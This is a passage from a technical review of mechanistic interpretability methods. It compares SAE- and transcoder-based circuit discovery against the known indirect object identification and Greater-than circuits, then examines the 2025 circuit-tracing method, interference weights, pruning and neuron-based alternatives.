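*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to the original model. It approximates each trained weight matrix $W$ by a product $AB$ of two sparse matrices, chosen to reproduce the outputs of $W$ on a small sample of real activations. Each unit between $A$ and $B$ reads from a few dimensions and writes to a few others. When Yan and colleagues replaced one MLP matrix, the result was as faithful to the original model as a transcoder, with less than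 1% of the training data. The circuits needed fewer units and connections for the same performance on tasks such as indirect object identification, including in a model with 27 billion parameters. In GPT-2 Small, they also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices at once, but then had to fine-tune the remaining weights. But because the method treats each matrix separately, a path through an MLP still crosses its neurons, and the path's strength still depends on which neurons are active.

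## Testing dictionary circuits against the indirect object identification circuit

Researchers have no list of the features a language model really uses, so they cannot check a dictionary against one. Reconstruction error, sparsity and readability are only indirect measures of a dictionary's quality. An alternative is to take a behaviour researchers have already explained by other means and see whether dictionary features lead to the same explanation.

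The usual test task is indirect object identification (IOI), for which researchers worked out a circuit of attention heads in 2022. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses it because the right answer is a single token, the prompts follow templates that vary in known ways, and earlier findings are available for comparison.

### How GPT-2 Small picks the name

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". John is the subject and appears twice, so the sentence should end in "Mary", the indirect object. GPT-2 Small gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject on 99.3% of 100,000 prompts, with an average difference of 3.56.

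They traced this preference backwards from the output with path patching. This technique replaces what one head sends along chosen routes with its value from another prompt, here one with three unrelated names, and leaves the head's other routes alone. The resulting circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads and works as follows:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John". Induction heads attend to the token just after it, which they find with the help of previous-token heads. Both kinds pass on that the name is a repeat and where it first appeared.
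2. At the last token, "to", S-inhibition heads (S for subject) attend to the second "John" and bring this information to the end of the prompt.
3. The information enters the queries of the name-mover heads and turns their attention away from "John".
4. The name movers attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output.

The S-inhibition heads carry a token signal, which identifies the repeated name, and a position signal, which identifies where that name first occurs. The position signal has the larger effect. Wang and colleagues traced it to the duplicate-token and induction heads but did not determine how the model represents position.

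The circuit also includes two negative name movers, which lower the score of the names they attend to, and eight backup name movers. The backups take over when the regular name movers fail. Removing all the regular ones lowered the logit difference by only 5%.

By itself, the circuit achieved 87% of the model's logit difference. For a harder test, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model, then compared the two. Removing random heads or a whole class of heads left the two behaving similarly. But a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal made their logit differences diverge by up to 3.09, almost as much as the original preference for "Mary". The circuit is therefore incomplete. It also leaves out the MLPs, although the model can't do the task without the MLPs after the first layer.

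### Recovering the heads from SAE codes

The simplest test is whether SAEs can find the right heads. O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, trained an SAE with only 200 features on the 768-dimensional outputs of all the heads in GPT-2 Small, so it compressed the outputs instead of expanding them. Ten prompts were enough to train it. Half were ordinary IOI prompts, and half had a third name in place of the repeated one, as in "When Elon and Sam finished their meeting, Andrej gave the model to", which has no clearly correct answer.

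For every prompt and head, they averaged the head's output over the token positions, ran it through the SAE, and recorded only which feature was most active. This feature's number is the head's code for that prompt. If $P$ is the set of codes a head produces on ordinary prompts and $N$ the set it produces on altered ones, the head's score is

$$u = \frac{|P \setminus N|}{|P \cup N|}.$$

For example, a head might have codes 3, 8 and 12 on ordinary prompts and codes 3 and 20 on altered ones. Two of its four distinct codes occur only on ordinary prompts, so it scores 0.5. A head whose codes are the same on both kinds of prompt scores 0.

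These scores identified the known heads for IOI, Greater-than and docstring completion better than three earlier methods, including ACDC. The one exception was docstring completion, where ACDC did better when the methods had to account for connections between heads. The whole procedure took less than 15 seconds on GPT-2 Small. It also picked out the negative name movers, which earlier algorithms had struggled to find.

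O'Neill and Bui then ran the model with only the selected heads intact and gave the others their activations from altered prompts.

| Heads left intact | Number | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| All heads | 144 | 3.55 |
| Circuit of Wang and colleagues | 26 | 4.11 |
| Circuit of O'Neill and Bui | 40 | 3.62 |
| Random heads outside their circuit | 40 | −2.23 |

O'Neill and Bui chose the cutoff that best matched the 26 heads in the known circuit, so their 40-head circuit is not independent of the known answer. The method is also correlational. A code that appears only on ordinary prompts shows that a head's output changes when a name is repeated, but not that the model uses the change. The codes have not been interpreted yet, so the result is only about where the computation takes place, not what the heads represent.

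### The same heads with different features

Ge and colleagues examined the features themselves, using the linear computation graphs described earlier. They traced the logit for "Mary" with Hierarchical Attribution and then broke down the attention scores of the important heads. IOI needs the second step because the S-inhibition heads act mainly through the name movers' queries. A graph with frozen attention patterns leaves out this effect.

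The table compares the heads behind these features with the original circuit. The notation 8.10 means head 10 of layer 8.

| Role | Wang and colleagues | Ge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | 2.2, 3.2, 4.1 |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | 5.5, 6.9 |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 7.3, 7.6, 8.10 |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 9.6, 9.9 |

Ge and colleagues describe their circuit as strongly consistent with the original. Seven of their ten heads have the same role in both. Hierarchical Attribution could not have found the negative name movers, because it drops every node with a negative attribution.

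They then compared two prompts that differ only in the order of the first two names. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", "Mary" activates a feature for the second member of a pair because it follows "and". At the second "John", an induction feature encodes that "and" came after the earlier "John". A feature at "to" uses this information to search for a name after "and", and the name movers locate "Mary" through the pair feature.

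This can't work when the sentence begins "When Mary and John", because "Mary" now comes before "and", and a token receives no information from later ones. Instead, "Mary" activates a feature for people or objects that are likely to be the main topic, and a different feature at "to" makes the name movers attend to "Mary". Both prompts use the same heads, so an account in terms of heads would treat the two mechanisms as one.

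Ge and colleagues exaggerate when they say the two circuits consist of completely different features. Their appendix lists several that do the same job in both, such as those for the tokens "John", "and" and "Mary". The circuits differ mainly in the features that determine where the name mover heads attend. Ge and colleagues studied one prompt of each kind, call their interpretation non-rigorous, and report no experiment that switches these features off.

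### What the position signal means

Kissane and colleagues provided the missing causal evidence. They set one SAE feature at a time to zero in the output of attention layer 5, which contains induction heads, and measured the logit difference. Three features had a noticeable effect, and all three seemed to respond to repeated tokens, depending on whether the earlier occurrence came before or after "and". This suggested that the position signal encodes which side of "and" the repeated name first appeared on.

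Kissane and colleagues tested the idea without using the SAE. They ran the model on altered prompts, recorded the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second mention of the subject, and inserted these outputs into the original run. In one experiment, the altered prompts had different names and extra text both at the start and between the two mentions of the subject. Only the side of "and" on which the subject first appeared stayed the same. Inserting the outputs preserved 93% of the logit difference, on a scale where setting them to zero preserves none.

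In another experiment they changed only the word "and", replacing it with "alongside". This preserved only 43%. So the model depends very little on the absolute position of the names or the distance between them, and a great deal on the word "and". The remaining 43% suggests that the model may also use something other than "and", although "alongside" could partly substitute for it.

Wang and colleagues had found heads that carry the signal and measured its effect, but their description of the signal was too loose to predict what would happen when "and" changed. In this case the SAE features suggested a more precise variable, and a test on new prompts supported it.

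### SAE features compared with supervised ones

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, asked whether SAE features could be used to control the computation. They described each prompt by three attributes: the indirect object, the subject, and which of the two comes first. For each place in the circuit, they computed a vector for every value of every attribute. The vector for "Mary" as the indirect object is

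$$v_{\text{IO}=\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{IO} = \text{Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[a],$$

the average activation over prompts with that indirect object minus the average over all prompts. An activation is then approximately the overall average plus three such vectors, one for each attribute.

To change the indirect object from "Mary" to "Anna", one subtracts the vector for "Mary" and adds the vector for "Anna". Makelov and colleagues compared each edit with inserting the real activation from a prompt that already had the desired attribute, such as one about Anna. The model predicted the same token after both interventions in more than 80% of cases, whichever attribute they edited. This sets a standard for SAEs because it shows that a dictionary with just three active features can describe and control these activations well.

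An SAE's features have no such labels, and the features that best describe the prompts may represent other concepts. So for each prompt, an algorithm chooses a few features to remove or add to bring the activation as close as possible to the real target. The test also measures how much of the original activation the edit removes, because otherwise a dictionary with one feature for every combination of names would pass easily by replacing the whole activation.

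In the 2024 version of the paper, changing features in SAEs trained on IOI prompts could edit the order of the names and, to a small extent, the indirect object. With SAEs trained on general web text, a clear effect often required changing 32 or more features. These SAEs did no better than IOI-trained SAEs whose decoder directions were random and fixed during training.

The SAEs trained on IOI prompts also showed occlusion, in which a dictionary learns one attribute and misses another. The queries of name mover 10.0 contain both the indirect object's name and the subject's, and removing either changes the logit difference by about 0.5. But the SAEs learned features for many indirect objects and few subjects. The indirect objects' vectors were slightly longer, and when Makelov and colleagues shortened them, the SAEs learned features for more subjects.

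The other problem is over-splitting. The order of the names has only two values, but the SAEs used ten or more features for it, each active on a small set of prompts with nothing obvious in common. Some of this comes from the training objective. In a toy model with two clusters of activations, an SAE with many suitably random features can have a lower loss than one with a single feature per cluster. In a circuit graph, over-splitting would turn one variable into many nodes, and occlusion would hide a variable in an error node.

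Results improved with better-trained SAEs. *SAEs discover meaningful features in the IOI task* (2024), published soon after the paper, reports a more thorough search for good SAEs. Gated SAEs, which compute whether a feature is active separately from how strongly it is active, performed better than the original kind, and top-k SAEs were usually better still. In the final version of the paper (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025), both newer kinds were competitive with the supervised features, even when an edit could change only two features.

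The SAEs that succeeded were trained on the task's own prompts, and the best ones had three active features, the same number as the supervised dictionary. Most feature circuits, however, use dictionaries trained on general text, and the original kind of SAE performed badly in these tests when trained that way.

The choice of attributes also limits the test. Makelov and colleagues took them from the head-level circuit and acknowledge that other choices might fit equally well. In a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store", the repeated name comes second exactly when it follows "and", so a feature for either property would get the same score. The altered prompts used by Kissane and colleagues can distinguish the two.

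### What agreement with a known circuit proves

Recovering the known heads is a real test of a method, since most heads are not in the circuit and a random choice does very badly. But errors in the reference circuit also become errors in the score. At least 14 of the 40 heads that O'Neill and Bui selected are not among the original 26. The comparison counts all of them as mistakes, though Wang and colleagues may have overlooked some of them. A method that missed the same heads as the original study would score better. O'Neill and Bui acknowledge that circuits found by hand may be incomplete or contain connections with no causal role.

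A more basic problem is that the indirect object identification circuit is coarser than the dictionary circuits it is supposed to test. It identifies heads, which are locations in the model, but labeling a feature also involves a claim about which variable is represented there. One could swap the labels of all the name mover features and still recover the right heads. To test which variable a feature represents, one needs prompts on which two candidate variables differ, and then an intervention to see which one the model follows.

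The answer is also well known, so someone who expects to find name movers can easily choose a threshold, a label or a set of attributes that produces them. For the same reason, Dunefsky and colleagues hid the text from themselves in their blind case studies with transcoders.

Automated researchers have the same advantage. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the published circuit, including its main kinds of heads and some individual heads by number. The answer wrongly credits the work to Anthropic and describes the S-inhibition heads as lowering the subject's logit, when their main role is to redirect the name movers' attention. An AI agent that appears to discover this circuit may therefore be repeating what it has read.

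### A benchmark for heads and variables

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) address some of these problems in *MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability. It covers four tasks: IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. They included the last two because researchers had hardly studied them. A private test set for IOI contains names and objects that don't appear in the public data. They also trained a model to carry out IOI with a circuit they had specified, so the correct edges are known for this model.

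The benchmark separates finding the right parts of a model from finding the right variables. For the first, it computes faithfulness at ten circuit sizes and combines the results. If $f(C_k)$ is the faithfulness of a circuit that keeps a share $k$ of the edges, the two scores are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

CPR (circuit performance ratio) rewards circuits that do the task well, and CMD (circuit-model distance) penalises any difference from the model's performance. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1.2 outperforms the model, which raises CPR but counts as an error of 0.2 in CMD. Leaving out the negative name movers could therefore improve CPR and worsen CMD.

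The original 26-head IOI circuit scored below the full model when Wang and colleagues tested it, but above the full model when O'Neill and Bui tested it using a different method of replacing the excluded heads. How a circuit compares with the full model can therefore depend on the replacement method.

Attribution patching and methods that learn which components to keep did best at finding the right parts. The benchmark also tests whether a method can pick out the part of an activation that represents a given concept, by swapping that part between prompts and checking whether the output changes as expected. Distributed alignment search, which uses supervision to learn the relevant directions, did best on this test. Mueller and colleagues found that SAE features were no better than the plain coordinates of the activation vector.

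This is a serious result for feature circuits because they rely on dictionary features being better units than neurons. However, people chose the variables in advance, which favours a method trained to find them. An SAE that splits one variable into ten features will do badly even if the ten together contain all the information. Makelov and colleagues allowed for this by choosing features separately for each prompt, and they trained their best SAEs on the task.

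### Circuit tracing on the Greater-than task

IOI is a poor test for transcoders because most of its known circuit consists of attention heads. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, instead uses the Greater-than task, whose circuit relies heavily on MLPs. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features on GPT-2 Small and built an attribution graph for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". They selected the features with the strongest effects on the ten most likely answers, then varied the starting year to see which final years each feature promoted.

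They expected features like the neurons that Hanna and colleagues had described in 2023, which promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones. Several features did promote large numbers, and in ordinary text they were active just before the larger numbers in a sequence. But their response to the starting year was less orderly:

- The strongest feature for the answer "18" promoted years above 12, and especially above 60, almost regardless of the starting year. It promoted "62" even after "1790".
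- One feature affected the output only for starting years from 6 to 14, and another only for 11.
- One feature was active for starting years below 27 and promoted small numbers, which is often wrong for this task.
- Another promoted even numbers after odd ones. In ordinary text it was also active on "and" in "pros and cons", so it may represent contrast in general.

Goodfire concludes that the transcoder found relevant and interpretable features, but that the picture is less clean than in the original study. Some features look more like entries in a lookup table than parts of a comparison. Dunefsky and colleagues had earlier applied an ordinary transcoder to the task and also found a feature that worked against it.

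Part of the difference may come from how the features were selected. Goodfire chose features using the single year 1711, while Hanna and colleagues combined many prompts, which would tend to remove features that matter for only one year. Goodfire also used direct logit attribution, one feature at a time, which misses indirect and combined effects. The features about even numbers could be real parts of the model that the earlier study missed, or a product of how the transcoder divides up the MLPs' output. The known circuit can't show which is true, because its nodes are not features. One could switch these features off in GPT-2 itself and see whether the predicted years change as the graph implies.

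## Which earlier problem each choice of the 2025 method answered

Goodfire built its graph for GPT-2 Small with the method that Ameisen and colleagues published in March 2025. Nearly every part of that method addresses a problem that researchers had encountered in 2023 or 2024. Ameisen and colleagues name the earlier work in some cases, but in others their method only resembles it.

### From the model to the graph

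The method starts by training a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and replacing every MLP output with the CLT's reconstruction. Attention still runs as usual. Ameisen and colleagues call the result the replacement model. It only approximates the original model. Even with their largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the two models' top predictions matched on only about 50% of the selected test prompts.

Ameisen and colleagues then build a local replacement model for a given prompt. It adds back the difference between the real MLP output and the CLT's reconstruction at every token and layer, and holds the attention patterns and normalisation divisors at their values from the original run. Every activation and output then matches the original exactly on that prompt, and the only nonlinearity left is the threshold that each feature applies to its own input. The researchers compare this to a Taylor approximation,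 which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it further away.

The graph has nodes for token embeddings, active features, errors and candidate outputs. Take a source feature $s$ at layer $\ell_s$ and token $c_s$, and a target feature $t$ at layer $\ell_t$ and token $c_t$. The edge between them is

$$\text{edge}_{s \to t} = f_s \sum_{k=\ell_s}^{\ell_t - 1} (d_s^{\,k})^T\, J^{\blacktriangledown}_{(c_s,\,k) \to (c_t,\,\ell_t)}\, e_t,$$

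where $f_s$ is the source's activation, $d_s^{\,k}$ is the decoder vector it uses for layer $k$, and $e_t$ is the target's encoder direction. The Jacobian $J^{\blacktriangledown}$ describes how a change in the residual stream at the source's token, after layer $k$, reaches the stream where the target reads it. The triangle stands for stop-gradients on the MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalisation divisors, so the backward pass treats all of them as constants.

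This leaves only the routes along the residual stream and through the OV circuits of attention heads, and $J^{\blacktriangledown}$ is the sum over these routes. The residual stream carries a vector forward unchanged, while a head multiplies it by the attention weight and the OV matrix. Suppose the source has an activation of 5 and writes only at layers 3 and 4, and the target reads at layer 6 of a later token. A single head in layer 5 connects the two tokens, with an attention weight of 0.5. After multiplication by the head's OV matrix, the source's two decoder vectors have dot products of 0.8 and 0.4 with the target's encoder direction. The edge is then $5 \times 0.5 \times (0.8 + 0.4) = 3.0$. A feature's input, before its threshold, is the sum of its incoming edges.

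Most of this formula comes from the transcoder paper. Dunefsky and colleagues had already multiplied a source's activation by the dot product of its decoder and the target's encoder, and used the frozen attention weight and the OV matrix to carry this product through a head. Ameisen and colleagues describe their core logic as essentially the same, extended to CLTs. The extension is the sum over the layers that a feature writes to.

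In the transcoder paper's graphs, attention heads can be nodes. In the 2025 graphs, the Jacobian instead adds up the routes through all the heads, so an edge shows that information moved between two tokens but not which head moved it.

### The methods side by side

The table compares this design with the earlier ones. A contrast input is a second prompt or a reference value, such as zero, that a method needs to measure an effect.

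| Method | Unit | MLP | Attention | Errors | Contrast input | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse feature circuits | SAE features | Original, using gradients | Original, using gradients | Nodes with inputs | Second prompt or zero | Average over a dataset |
| Othello-GPT circuits | SAE features | Original, gates frozen | Patterns frozen, scores analysed separately | Left out | None | One input |
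| Transcoder circuits | Transcoder features | One transcoder per layer | Patterns frozen | Optional nodes | None | One prompt, plus fixed weights |
| Linear computation graphs | Transcoder and attention SAE features | One transcoder per layer | Patterns frozen, scores analysed separately | Deleted | None | One prompt |
| Jacobian SAEs | SAE features on both sides of an MLP | Original, with a penalty on connections | Not covered | Left out | None | One MLP at one token |
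| Circuit tracing | CLT features | CLT | Patterns frozen | Nodes without inputs | None | One prompt |

Circuit tracing is closest to transcoder circuits, but it lets each feature write to several layers and makes error nodes a standard part of the graph.

### Transcoders that write to several layers

Connections through an ordinary MLP depend on its neurons, so they change from prompt to prompt. Transcoders remove this dependence. Ameisen and colleagues give much the same reason for choosing transcoders, arguing that SAEs decompose a model's representations, whereas circuit analysis requires decomposing its computations. They name the work of Dunefsky and colleagues and of Ge and colleagues as the most similar to their own.

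The drawback is that the graph describes the CLT's approximation of the MLPs. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%, with 88 features active per token. A CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger model, had more features (30 million) and more of them active per token (235), but its error was higher, at 21.7%.

Letting each feature write to several layers deals with the chains of near-identical features that per-layer dictionaries produce. The precursor is the same team's work on crosscoders, and Ameisen and colleagues list the merging of redundant features as a difference between their method and the two transcoder papers. However, this choice requires training many more weights and risks merging steps that the model actually takes one after another.

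### Error nodes without inputs

A replacement model that agrees with the original on only half of the test prompts is a poor guide to any particular output. Ge and colleagues left reconstruction errors out of their graphs, while Marks and colleagues included them as nodes. Dunefsky and colleagues suggested adding error nodes to transcoder circuits, crediting Marks and colleagues, and Ameisen and colleagues made them a standard part of the 2025 method.

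Error nodes differ slightly between the two methods. In a sparse feature circuit, an error node can have incoming edges because the original MLP is still there and has gradients. In an attribution graph, an error node is a constant that corrects the activations, so it has no incoming edges. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a 2026 survey, explains that the replacement model reproduces the original on a fixed prompt because the error nodes absorb whatever the transcoders miss. The exact match is therefore not evidence that the graph contains the right features.

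Tracing also has to stop wherever an error node supplies most of the input. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Haiku refuses a request for malware written in scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled tokens are error nodes, so one can't trace the refusal back to the words that caused it. This doesn't surprise them, since the CLT was trained on little text of this kind.

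### Frozen attention patterns

Ameisen and colleagues credit frozen attention patterns to Elhage and colleagues, and note that Dunefsky and colleagues used them too. Because the patterns are frozen, the graph can't show why a head attended to a token.

In one of Ameisen and colleagues' main examples, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate features that promote the word's first letter in the right position, and these lead to features that promote "DAG". But "National" has very little influence on the output in the graph. They suspect that it acts mainly by changing where attention heads attend, which the graph leaves out.

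### One prompt in place of many pairs

Marks and colleagues mostly compared pairs of prompts and averaged the effects over a dataset. Comparing pairs misses any feature that is equally active on both prompts, and averaging can blend different mechanisms, such as the two that Ge and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small for different orders of the same names. An attribution graph avoids both problems because it gives the direct effects on a single prompt.

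Ameisen and colleagues don't present this choice as an answer to the problems with prompt pairs, so the connection to Marks and colleagues is only a resemblance. Other researchers had already traced single inputs in Othello-GPT and GPT-2. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) write in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that the Anthropic team's "primary motivation" for studying attribution graphs was to avoid misleading weights between features.

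But such graphs are hard to generalise from. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues call them "execution traces" in *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*, an August 2025 joint review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general.

Combining graphs is difficult because similar prompts may activate different features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Features also became less general as the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) grew.

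A graph of active features also omits features that the model has suppressed. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. When Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan, the suppressed features are inactive, so the graph doesn't include them. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing such prompts with ones about an unknown "Michael Batkin". They expect such pairs to be important in future circuit analysis, which brings back contrast inputs as a way to choose which inactive features to include.

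### Interference weights

Transcoders seemed to let researchers read a model's general circuits from a table of fixed weights, without analyzing each prompt separately. For a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), the weight $V_{st}$ from source feature $s$ to target feature $t$ along the residual stream is the sum of the dot products of the target's encoder direction with each decoder vector that the source writes before the target reads.

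All the features share one residual stream, so nearly every pair has some weight between them. If two features never activate together, the weight between them has no effect on what the model does, however large it is. Ameisen and colleagues call such weights interference.

A rough calculation shows how this can overwhelm the real connections. Suppose the stream has 1,024 dimensions and the dictionary has 10 million features with random directions of length one. The dot product of a decoder and an encoder then has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{1024} \approx 0.03$. A single target would have about 7,000 weights above 0.1 by chance alone, and a real connection of that strength would be indistinguishable from them. Real features don't have random directions, but they must still fit into far fewer dimensions than there are features.

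The 18-layer model shows signs of this problem. Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest weights for a feature that promotes the names of games, and many of the connected features had no clear relation to games. They also took 1,000 features from their addition graphs and examined all their connections over about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest one-in-a-million positive weights, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together. This isn't conclusive, since the sample may have missed the rare texts where those features are both active.

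Dunefsky and colleagues had met a small version of the problem in GPT-2 Small, where the largest weights into a feature were often not its largest contributions on real text. One remedy is to combine each weight with data on how often and how strongly the two features are active together. Ameisen and colleagues use

$$V^{\text{TWERA}}_{st} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_t\, f_s]}{\mathbb{E}[f_t]}\; V_{st},$$

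where TWERA stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution. The fraction is the source's average activation, weighted by the target's. A weight of 2 between features that never coincide gets a score of 0, while a weight of 0.1 gets a score of 0.8 if the source's weighted average is 8. They note that Dunefsky and colleagues had computed a similar average without weighting by the target's activation.

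With this score, many more of the game feature's connections made sense. But some extremely small weights also scored highly, so the ranking depends heavily on which features occur together. The score also misses inhibition. If a source feature always turns its target off, the two are never active together, and the connection scores 0 even though it may be important.

Another remedy is to study a narrow task. Ameisen and colleagues looked only at the features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 prompts that ask for the sum of two numbers from 0 to 99. Most of the weights between these features were interpretable. For example, features that promote numbers ending in 5 receive input from features for sums like 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. Addition is unusually easy to study this way because one can list every input. Ameisen and colleagues mostly found weights between features hard to understand outside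 particular prompts. Weights that hold for every input had been the main motivation for transcoder circuits, but they have only a secondary role in circuit tracing.

### Pruning by total influence

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so the graph needs pruning. The transcoder paper's greedy path search can miss influence that is spread over many weak paths, and Ge and colleagues' Hierarchical Attribution drops every node with a negative contribution. Ameisen and colleagues list their "more global" pruning as one of the differences from these two papers.

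They replace every edge by its absolute value and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, the total influence of each node on every other along paths of any length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

Suppose an output receives 5 from one feature and −2 from another. Their direct influences are $5/7 \approx 0.71$ and $2/7 \approx 0.29$. Hierarchical Attribution would have dropped the second, inhibiting feature. Weak paths also add up, so a source with ten paths of strength 0.03 has a total influence of 0.3.

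The algorithm keeps the highest-ranked nodes that together have about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500, while the share of the behaviour that the graph explains falls by 20%. On one acronym prompt, keeping 95% of the influence left 236 nodes and a completeness score of 0.87, while the default of 80% left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70.

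Ameisen and colleagues say they chose the thresholds by hand. Because the method uses absolute values, two large inputs that cancel each other still count as influential. Many pruned graphs have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so the researchers group features with similar roles into "supernodes" by hand. They tried to automate this, but no method produced all the groupings they needed.

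The joint review suggests that much of a graph's sparsity should come from pruning. For a given number of features in the final graph, Lindsey and colleagues found it best to train a transcoder with about 5 to 10 times as many active features and then prune. Training for the final sparsity from the start gave worse graphs.

### Perturbation tests

An exact graph can still mispredict the effect of changing a feature, because of self-repair or because the transcoder works differently from the MLP. Ameisen and colleagues therefore test their graphs by changing features in the original model. They list activation patching among the common techniques for such tests but don't single out a precursor. The most similar earlier check is the comparison with direct patching in Othello-GPT.

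CLT features are awkward to patch because each one writes to several layers. Suppose a feature writes to layers 2 and 3, and part of layer 3's output in the original model depends on layer 2's output. Adding the change at both layers while the model runs would count that part of layer 3's output twice. Ameisen and colleagues instead compute the changed MLP outputs in advance, hold MLP outputs at these values up to a chosen layer, and let later MLPs respond.

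For Haiku with the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph had one pathway for the last digit of the sum and others for its approximate size. Reversing the sign of the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98. This seems to support separate pathways, since the tens digit stayed the same and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. Reversing the features for the 9 fits less well, because it gave 91, where the same logic predicts 92 (6 + 6 = 12).

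A broader test removed every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. This is good evidence that the graphs are useful, but the test is easier to pass than it sounds. The patch writes the source's decoder vectors into the residual stream while the attention patterns stay frozen, so the direct effect on a target is almost guaranteed to match its edge. It is more informative to check whether the target then affects other features as the graph predicts.

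The case studies are lenient in other ways. The researchers often tried several layer ranges and used the one with the largest effect. Setting a feature to zero often didn't change the output, so they used negative values, sometimes several times the size of the original activation. When they compared the local replacement model with the original more generally, the effects of a change had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the models diverged over further layers.

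### A comparison of eleven transcoder designs

Ameisen and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) were better than per-layer transcoders with the same number of features. The joint review tested whether other groups would reach the same conclusion. Four teams split the training and testing of eleven designs, according to Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*.

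Lindsey and colleagues compared designs with roughly equal numbers of parameters in GPT-2 Small. They used the replacement score, which measures how much of the influence on the output traces back to tokens rather than error nodes. CLTs generally did best for a given number of active features, and did so again in Llama 3.2 1B. But they describe the per-layer transcoders as "not dramatically worse", which matters to anyone who lacks the resources to train a CLT.

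The researchers had hoped that skip transcoders would provide the same benefit with fewer resources, since a linear shortcut also lets a feature's output pass through later layers. In GPT-2, the shortcut lowered reconstruction error but didn't improve the replacement score. They suspect the shortcut also carries errors forward from earlier layers. In Llama, skip transcoders did somewhat better than ordinary ones but not as well as CLTs.

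Another experiment trained a set of skip transcoders further so that the whole replacement model's predictions would be closer to GPT-2's. The KL divergence between the two models' predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705. A replacement model that predicts more like the original therefore doesn't necessarily give graphs with less influence from errors.

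The review does not settle why cross-layer connections help or what they correspond to in the original model. The advantage may also depend on the kind of model. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that the two designs behaved very similarly when they replaced MLPs in an image model.

Both designs may also distort the geometry of a model's representations. Other researchers have presented evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations, whereas attribution graphs of addition show separate lookup-table features for different combinations of inputs. Lindsey and colleagues say that transcoders can "shatter" such geometric structures because training rewards them for preserving information but not its shape.

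### Neurons as the units

In January 2026, Arora and colleagues questioned the decision to replace the MLPs at all. They argue that earlier comparisons made neurons look worse than they are. Marks and colleagues had used the coordinates of the MLP's output as their neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used the hidden activations inside the MLP, where the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, and needed about a hundredth as many units for the same performance.

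With integrated gradients, these neurons still did slightly worse than SAE features, but switching to RelP eliminated the difference. On the subject-verb agreement tasks of Marks and colleagues, about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B gave almost perfect faithfulness and completeness. The edges were less sparse, and reaching 80% faithfulness took about 100,000 of them among the 1,000 most important neurons.

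They also repeated one of Anthropic's case studies, in which a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. With their method, they found 257 important neurons in the instruction-tuned version of Llama. They picked out 23 with clear descriptions, which fell into the same six groups the Anthropic team had found in Haiku, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five of the groups altered the model's top answer. Across 50 similar questions, adjusting a single neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

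Arora and colleagues criticise the neuron baseline in the circuit tracing paper because the paper included only neurons above an activation threshold and never tested the same tracing algorithm on all of them. The objection is fair, but their own sparsity tests compare neurons with SAEs, not CLTs. They also removed 12 neurons by hand from their case study circuits, and acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

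Neuron graphs need no error nodes for the MLPs, because the neurons reproduce each MLP exactly. However, they lack weights that are the same on every prompt, since RelP's frozen gates depend on the input, as in the Othello work. This would have been a serious loss in 2024, when such weights were the main argument for transcoders, but interference makes it less serious.

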